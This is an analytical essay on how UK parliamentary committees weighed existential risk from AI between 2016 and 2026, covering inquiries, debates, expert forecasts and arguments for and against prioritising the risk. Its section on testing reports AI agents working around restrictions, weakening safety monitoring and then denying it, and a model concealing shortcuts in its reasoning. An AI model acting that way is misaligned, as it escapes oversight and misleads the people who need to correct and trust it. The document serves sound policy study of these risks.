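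The members had changed their questions too. In 2016 nobody asked Osborne whether AI might be catastrophic, and he appeared with a consultant, an education researcher and an innovation official. In 2023 he shared a panel with someone who had written to the committee about existential risk, and Bell asked him directly. The two transcripts therefore differ partly because of the committee. But Osborne did not have to call the danger realistic, and he had a good deal to lose by exaggerating it, since he had co-founded a company that sold AI to the police and others.

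### The reports of 2023 and 2024

The committee, by then renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published an interim report on 31 August 2023. It set out twelve challenges that AI governance would have to meet, such as bias, privacy and access to data. The twelfth was the "existential challenge". The members wrote that some people thought AI was a major threat to human life, and that if this was possible, governance needed to protect national security. The word "existential" had appeared in the 2016 report only in the name of a Cambridge research centre.

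The wording was still cautious. By writing "Some people think", the committee reported the view without endorsing it, and national security was an odd category for a danger that might come from a British laboratory as easily as from an enemy. But listing the danger meant that the committee expected ministers to have a policy on it, something the researchers had failed to achieve in 2016 and 2018.

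That November the government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Lords AI committee had asked for a global summit by the end of 2019, but on ethics rather than the most dangerous systems. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The Commons committee published its final report on 28 May 2024. The members kept the twelve challenges and advised the next government to be ready to introduce an AI law if existing regulators and the companies' voluntary promises proved inadequate. They were concerned that some developers had not given the new institute access to their models before release. Parliament dissolved two days later for a general election, as had also happened at the end of the 2016 inquiry.

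In 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held an inquiry, *Large language models*, into the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The first transcript, from 12 September, lists Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government taskforce that became the Safety Institute, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. A week later the committee questioned Russell, who had never presented his warnings about badly chosen objectives to the earlier committees in person.

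Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), went further than the Lords AI committee had in 2018 by judging the likelihood of existential risk over specific periods. The members found that the likelihood was not zero, but thought it almost certain that no such risk would materialise within three years and highly likely that none would within a decade. They wrote that the government had a duty to monitor the risk, but should not let this distract it from the opportunities or from more limited and immediate dangers. They thought ministers had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and needed to rebalance their approach.

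Anyone can check these forecasts later, unlike the 2018 committee's remark that the real risks were "more mundane". "Non-zero" is less helpful because it describes both Ord's one in ten estimate for AI and his one in a billion estimate for the explosion of a nearby star, and a government would presumably want to respond to them differently. A decade of probable safety is reassuring only if the necessary precautions take less than a decade to develop, which the researchers had doubted since 2016.

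The two committees also gave ministers contrasting criticisms within four months. One said they were too preoccupied with extreme dangers, and the other said their new institute could not get access to the models it was supposed to test. Both may have been right, because a government can talk a great deal about the dangers of AI models without having the power to inspect them.

### Superintelligence at Westminster, 2025–2026

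Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. It had still not made those rules law when the subject returned to Parliament in late 2025, through the Security Service.

On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, included AI in his annual account of threats to the country. The House of Lords Library reported that he spoke of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that might escape human control. He said he was choosing his words carefully and was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". Witnesses in 2016 had brought up Hollywood as a reason to change the subject, but McCallum went on to say that people should expect organisations like his to be thinking deeply about these risks.

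On 17 December the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has long argued that people may never be able to control a superintelligence. The committee's transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), shows that he shared the session with Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who studies how people use AI at work. Extinction belongs in a human rights inquiry because it would violate everybody's right to life, but no earlier committee had approached it that way.

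The government gave its own view the same day, in a written answer copied by Parallel Parliament. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the technology department, wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". She added that more capable AI might worsen existing risks and create new ones, for which the country had to be prepared. She gave the job of collecting evidence to the AI Security Institute.

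#### The Lords debates of January 2026

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate on the risks of AI in Grand Committee, where peers discuss a subject without voting on it. According to Hansard (2026), he called the arrival of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". He thanked ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, for helping him prepare the speech.

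Fairfax cited McCallum's warning but shortened "potential future risks" to "risks", which made an official who was careful to avoid alarm sound more alarmed than he was. Fairfax also relied on a 2023 statement, signed by leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the transcript published by Westminster Brief, he closed by asking ministers for "conviction and passionate intensity" and said he feared they might have a window of only about five years.

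Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park used the same statement. Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026) records that he acknowledged the benefits of AI in medicine but thought it would be mad to ignore the dangers when winners of Nobel prizes and Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing, were warning of extinction. This is a fairly good argument from authority, since some of the people he meant had built the technology and had little to gain from frightening the public about it. The heads of companies are weaker witnesses because, although they may be sincere, telling investors that a product could be powerful enough to end the world also advertises it.

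In the debates of 2018 and 2022, by contrast, peers who mentioned more general AI did so briefly while making other points. Outside help explains part of the change. In 2016 the researchers sent written evidence and hoped a committee would use it. By 2026 campaigners were working directly with individual peers, who could raise the subject without persuading a committee to agree on a text.

Ministers remained more guarded than the peers who questioned them. When superintelligence came up at Lords question time on 26 January 2026, the government replied that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether it was achievable (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*). The Commons committee had written nearly the same about general AI in 2016. By 2026, however, the government could point to an institute whose work included identifying the risks of the most advanced systems.

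When peers returned to the subject three days later, one quoted an essay published that week by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. According to Westminster Brief, Amodei had warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. He expected AI "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", and feared that individuals might use it to make biological weapons that could kill millions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper about the cleaning robot that MPs had summarised in one sentence in 2016, also lists Amodei as its first author. The peer who quoted him told the House that nobody should be in any doubt about the risks, and also cited a report that the AI Security Institute had published in December.

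### The government's position at the end of 2026

In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published what was in effect a reply from Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, titled "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI". Burnham wanted all nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and he warned that AI might be near a tipping point where it would improve itself without human direction. Turing's successors had described that possibility in the 1960s, but the 2016 and 2018 committees had left it out of their reports.

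Burnham planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate what he called a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good purposes. None of these expressly limits how capable AI may become, though the commission that MPs proposed in 2016 would have had the authority to consider such limits. Independent checks would come closest to a limit if the checkers could stop a release.

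*Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill. He had reason to, because the companies with the most powerful models are mostly American, and a British law alone does little to reduce a danger that crosses borders. But Britain does not need a treaty to require companies to let its own institute test the models they sell there, and the Commons committee had found in 2024 that voluntary promises did not always secure this access.

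Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair. The Liaison Committee had asked for one in December 2020.

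## Whether the reasons for setting the risk aside were sound

Between 2016 and 2018, witnesses and committee members gave four reasons for spending little time on the risk that people might lose control of advanced AI. They said that it was too distant, that discussing it distracted from present harms, that ordinary testing and regulation would deal with the risk, and that experts disagreed too much for anyone to legislate usefully.

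### The danger was too distant

Nick Jennings did not expect anyone in the committee room to be troubled by out-of-control machines in their lifetime, AAAI and UKCRC put superintelligence many decades away, and the Lords committee saw "little to no progress" towards general AI. The argument for setting the risk aside doesn't depend on an exact date. Money and time spent on a distant danger can't be spent on a near one, and people who start very early will probably waste much of their effort because they have to guess what the technology will look like. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted this last point for most technologies, but not for AI.

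The experts he cited gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050. The dates match those in Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a reissue of the 2014 survey that was probably his source. The median respondent also gave a 90% chance by 2075, about as far ahead as Jennings was looking.

Later surveys mostly produced similar dates, but their questions differed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading conferences. They gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, that date was 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. For machines being able to fully automate every occupation, however, the even-odds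 date in the 2023 survey was 2116. Machines better than people at every task ought to be able to do every job, so the 69-year difference must come largely from the wording of the questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which it surveyed a panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting events). Under this definition, AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

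| Survey | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2014 | Machines do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
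| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The 2026 dates apply only if the milestone arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying that by the 50% chance given for 2050 yields roughly 40% by that year, a little lower than the figure MPs heard in 2016. This doesn't mean that experts had become more sceptical, because "most professions, as well as a typical person" is a much lower bar than the one the panel used (although it does include physical work). A system could also become dangerous without meeting either definition, for instance if it were good at AI research but poor at everything else.

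#### Forecasts and outcomes

By late 2026 people could check some of the shorter-term forecasts. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI appears to have solved a problem that hard in September 2026, 28 years ahead of that estimate, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

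Todd, who had himself put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated AI progress in software. In April 2026 the best AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a human expert about an hour and a half. The median expert expected the task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but before the survey closed a new model had already reached 3.1 hours.

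On the other side, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecaster in one survey was mostly right about how AI would score on tests related to AI research. But half of those forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030, so their accuracy gives little support to the view that it is remote. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. AI can evidently advance very fast in mathematics and programming while most of the economy changes little.

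The shortest forecasts came from people who had long expected rapid change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) predicted that in 2027 an AI company would probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI and do better than it would with the best human team. The most bullish of the forecasters had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself.

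Jennings's forecast still has decades to run if he meant that no machine would escape human control in the lifetime of anyone in the room. If he meant that nobody would have reason to worry about it, the forecast failed within about ten years. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that by September 2026 Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

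#### What a 10% chance is worth

The committees could not have known any of this. But Cotton-Barratt had also told MPs that there was possibly a 10% chance of human-level AI in the 2020s, and a small chance of something very bad can justify preparing for it.

Suppose a minister in 2016 accepted a 10% chance within about fifteen years. Suppose also that such AI, if it arrived, had a 5% chance of killing everyone. (In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 5% is the median answer from 655 researchers to a slightly different question, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years.)

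10% × 5% = 0.5%, or 1 in 200

Britain had about 66 million people, so the expected loss was 330,000 British lives. Transport officials then valued preventing a road death at about £1.8 million. At that value, the loss comes to £594 billion, or about £355 billion after fifteen years of the Treasury's standard discount. A research programme at £10 million a year would cost £150 million over those fifteen years and would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about one part in 2,400.

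A sceptic would dispute most of this, starting with the 5%. Human-level AI has never existed, so the figure is an opinion from people whose expertise is in building AI. If the real figure were one in a million, removing the whole risk would be worth only about £7 million, and the programme would be a waste of money. Research done in 2016 might also have failed to reduce the risk, or increased it by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development. The £10 million a year could also have been spent on something else, such as preparing for a pandemic.

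In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) objected to how the field uses this kind of arithmetic. They worked at FHI and CSER, the institutes that had warned Parliament, and thought the study of catastrophes vital. But they argued that the field's most influential approach rests on a moral view that few people share, in which vast numbers of possible future lives can outweigh the people alive today. The example above avoids this objection because it counts only people already living in Britain. They also complained that the field had neglected established methods of risk assessment, and this criticism does apply to the example, which simply multiplies one uncertain guess by another.

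In *Big bang, low bar*, Price later defended the more modest principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. To set this risk aside because it was distant, the committees needed evidence that it was extremely unlikely in the period when preparation would help. Jennings asserted something like this, but neither he nor anyone else showed that it was true.

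### Talk of distant risks draws attention from present harms

Political attention is limited, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had two hearings. Every question about Skynet took time that members could have spent on biased algorithms or patient records. Rob Buckingham warned the committee that hypothetical discussions "can go down all sorts of rabbit holes". Critics have since added that AI companies may like talking about hypothetical future machines because it delays regulation of the products they sell now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North choose which risk counts as the most important, while misinformation is already doing harm in countries such as Kenya.

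Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Participants saw five news headlines with short opening texts about either the catastrophic risks of AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

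The doomsday headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The one contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. But only the second experiment had British participants, so they never repeated the test in Britain.

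The experiments tested how members of the public reacted to a few headlines, whereas the worry in Parliament was about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Unlike a survey respondent, a minister with one small AI team may have to choose between subjects.

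The inquiries offer a little evidence on whether concern about superintelligence distracts institutions from present harms. In 2018 the Lords committee published 74 conclusions and recommendations and said almost nothing about superintelligence. Ministers still postponed or refused many of those on present harms, and superintelligence can hardly have distracted them. But in 2024 a different Lords committee thought that the government's idea of AI safety had become too narrow, so the objection about distraction may have been stronger after the Bletchley Park summit than before it.

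*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps. Its proponents say, for instance, that talk of extinction creates hype and attracts investment, which leaves less attention for present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then made people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that talk about risk could distract people if it is abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist and plays down current harms. The "Terminator" exchange in 2016 was something of that kind, but the written evidence from Oxford and Cambridge was more careful.

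#### Near-term and long-term

The objection also assumes that the two kinds of risk are separate and compete for attention. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had both been involved in giving evidence to the Lords committee, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that this division was a mistake. Work on one often helps the other. Researchers who learn to explain a medical system's decisions may also be better able to check a much more capable system, and the rules that governments write for today's systems may shape how they treat later ones.

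Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone took the division apart in a 2020 conference paper, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They found that people were using the two labels for four different things:

- whether the AI is like today's or much more advanced;
- whether its effects are immediate or last a long time;
- how certain the effects are;
- how extreme they are.

Risks from existing technology can still be severe or long-lasting. An AI arms race could begin with current technology and end in disaster, and mass surveillance, which already exists, could last for generations. The Lords committee wrote about both in 2018 but described the real risks as "mundane", a word that suggests certain and moderate harm.

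*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that existing kinds of AI could contribute to a catastrophe by worsening other dangers, such as nuclear war. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp line around catastrophic risks when defining AI safety.

The distinction between immediate and existential risks is still useful, because work on one is not a substitute for work on the other. A rule on consent for sharing medical records protects patients but does nothing about a machine with the wrong goals. Hoes and Gilardi also found that their participants' ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups, so ordinary people seem to see a difference too. But the committees' favourite near-term problem, how to verify a system that learns, belonged to both categories. The committees could have explained why it mattered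 for advanced AI in one more paragraph, without giving less attention to driverless cars.

### Ordinary testing and regulation would suffice

When Nicola Blackwood asked in 2016 what the government should do, Buckingham told her, "One word: test." Philip Nelson said people were comfortable flying because a civil aviation authority regulates it and investigators look into every accident. Jennings told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that regulators should control the uses of AI and leave its basic methods alone. Flying did become very safe through tests, investigations and gradual rules, without people first having to agree on the worst harm an aeroplane could cause.

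The comparison depends on AI resembling aircraft in two ways. An aircraft doesn't behave differently because it is being tested, and even a terrible crash leaves other people to investigate it and fix the rest of the fleet. Nick Bostrom's reply about the off switch suggests that a clever enough machine might behave differently under test, and an existential catastrophe would by definition rule out that kind of recovery.

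In 2026 AI companies published reports relevant to this question. Their models increasingly worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. That month Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. ABC News reported that two OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one falsely denied doing so.

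A defender of Nelson could point out that the companies found these faults, published them and changed their practices, roughly as aviation learns from near misses. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. None of the incidents involved a machine trying to take over, and OpenAI thought its agents might simply have been too persistent.

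But they also show weaknesses in the approach. Some of Claude's actions happened during the tests, before there was a product or customer for a regulator of AI uses to examine. Some cases came to light months later. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for what its agents had done to the monitoring, whereas an air accident investigator would be expected to find one.

Google described a related problem in October. During training, it had accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then mentioned shortcuts much less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention more than tripled. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it had improved.

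Aviation regulators can also ground a fleet. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of a real risk that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They said that the world lacked the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026) reported that the signatories, including Dario Amodei, wanted the American government to help slow the release of advanced models. In the statement itself, they asked only for the means to control the pace.

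Nelson may still be right that proper regulation would be enough, but the committees were wrong to treat it as something that already existed or would easily follow. In 2026 Britain still had no dedicated AI law, and the people building the most capable systems were telling governments that nobody yet knew how to regulate the pace of development.

### Experts disagreed and it was too early to legislate

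MPs have no good way to decide who is right when experts disagree about a machine that nobody has built. If Parliament legislates anyway, it may regulate the wrong thing and find the law hard to change. Even Cotton-Barratt told MPs not to try to settle the long-term questions.

Later events support that advice. In 2016 the most impressive AI was a program that played Go. The systems that later changed politicians' minds were language models, which almost nobody discussed at the earlier inquiries. A detailed statute from 2018 would probably have covered the wrong systems and regulated the wrong features, and campaigners would have spent years trying to amend it.

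But the committees had many options other than legislation. They could have asked a research council to fund work on alignment, as Cotton-Barratt had suggested. They could also have asked the Government Office for Science to report every two years on progress towards general AI. Price had wanted a permanent body that could have done this. Neither step required anyone to know who was right, and governments often fund research on a question because it is disputed.

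Experts still disagreed widely about existential risk from AI in the 2020s. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who thought it was effectively zero. Many of the AI experts surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. This may explain some of the disagreement, although AI safety researchers probably chose the subject because they were already worried.

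*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects some more recent estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those interviewed disagreed about when it might happen and what governments should do. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have a stronger motive to believe their work will change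 the world.

This kind of disagreement doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years was 5%, but the mean was 14.4% because a minority gave much higher figures. A minister who could not tell which group to trust would have had to take both groups' estimates seriously.

The confident minority is sometimes right, too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. AI appears to have solved one about a year later.

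### Judging the committees on what they knew

The committees deserve some allowance for hindsight. By Cotton-Barratt's figures, the typical expert saw perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI before 2030. Faulty algorithms and careless use of patient data were already harming people or could easily do so. The researchers worried about existential risk had not asked for a law, and the Commons committee recommended the commission they wanted. If a committee had spent half its time on superintelligence in 2016, it would probably have lost ministers' attention and achieved less on everything else.

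Fast progress since then also supports only the first step in the argument for concern, that people may build very capable machines sooner than most experts expected. It doesn't show that such machines will have dangerous goals or that people will be unable to correct them. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence on those points, but estimating a probability of extinction from a tampered monitoring system requires many further assumptions.

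So the committees had a reasonable case for spending most of their time on the near term, but that doesn't excuse everything they left out. The Commons committee printed a disputed forecast about jobs but left out the forecast about human-level AI that it had heard from Cotton-Barratt. The Lords committee relied on a single witness for its view that there had been little progress, and did not ask anyone to tell it if that changed. They could have avoided these mistakes in 2016 and 2018 without predicting the future any better.

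Many well-informed people, most famously LeCun, still think the danger is overstated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public, though someone can expect this and still see a small risk of disaster. If the sceptics turn out to be right, the committees will have been right to put other subjects first, and a short official report on general AI every couple of years would have been unnecessary, though it would have cost very little.
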